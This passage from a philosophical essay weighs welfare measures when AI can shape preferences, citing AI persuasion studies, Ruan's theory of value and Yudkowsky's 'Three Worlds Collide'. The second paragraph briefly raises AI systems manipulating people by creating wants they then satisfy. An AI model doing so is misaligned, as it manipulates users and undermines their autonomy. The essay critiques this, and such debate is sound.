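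The pull and the idea that people do best when their values fit their surroundings are both assumptions of the model, not findings. But Tomašev and colleagues also cite experiments on real people. In one, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. A system could therefore change someone like Bob in either direction, and the change towards accurate beliefs seems much easier to defend.

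Other writers think preference satisfaction stops being a good measure of welfare once systems can shape people's preferences. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Ruan would instead judge a system by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, including their health, relationships and control over their own lives. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that autonomy is more than one of the things people want, because it also affects whether their preferences are a sound basis for judging welfare.

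Neither work includes an experiment. The contented patient shows that the criticism is convincing against a simple total. But an official who replaces preferences with a list of what makes people flourish may include sight, as Nussbaum once did, and overrule Beth. Her preferences could still count if nobody had shaped them to make her easier to satisfy.

### An offer to end suffering

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" (2009) raises these questions about all of humanity. Human explorers meet aliens who have rid themselves of suffering and are appalled that humans haven't. The aliens propose to alter humans to end their suffering too. Many of the humans are horrified, although the altered people would presumably be glad of the change.

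If the aliens are right about how happy the altered humans would be, a simple total and people's final preferences both favour accepting. People's initial preferences favour refusing if most people care more about remaining as they are than about avoiding pain. On Pettigrew's method, the answer depends on how much weight the altered selves get.

But few people want to keep every kind of suffering. Someone with bone cancer already wants the pain to stop, so ending it would satisfy an existing desire, and even the strictest preference-affecting view would count that as a benefit. A widow, by contrast, may want to go on grieving because she thinks grief is part of loving her husband. If she is right, the aliens couldn't remove her grief and leave her love unchanged. The aliens could do a great deal of good by treating the cancer pain and leaving the grief to those who want it.

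The story also includes a second species, which eats most of its conscious young and thinks it is right to do so. The humans want to stop this, whatever the parents prefer. They can consistently do this and still refuse the aliens' offer for themselves, because the parents' way of life kills their children, whereas a widow's grief mainly hurts the widow herself. Owen and Beth differ in the same way. But human children suffer too, and they haven't chosen to. A parent who refuses the aliens' help on a child's behalf would have to show that the pain is good for the child, not just that the parent wants humanity to stay as it is.
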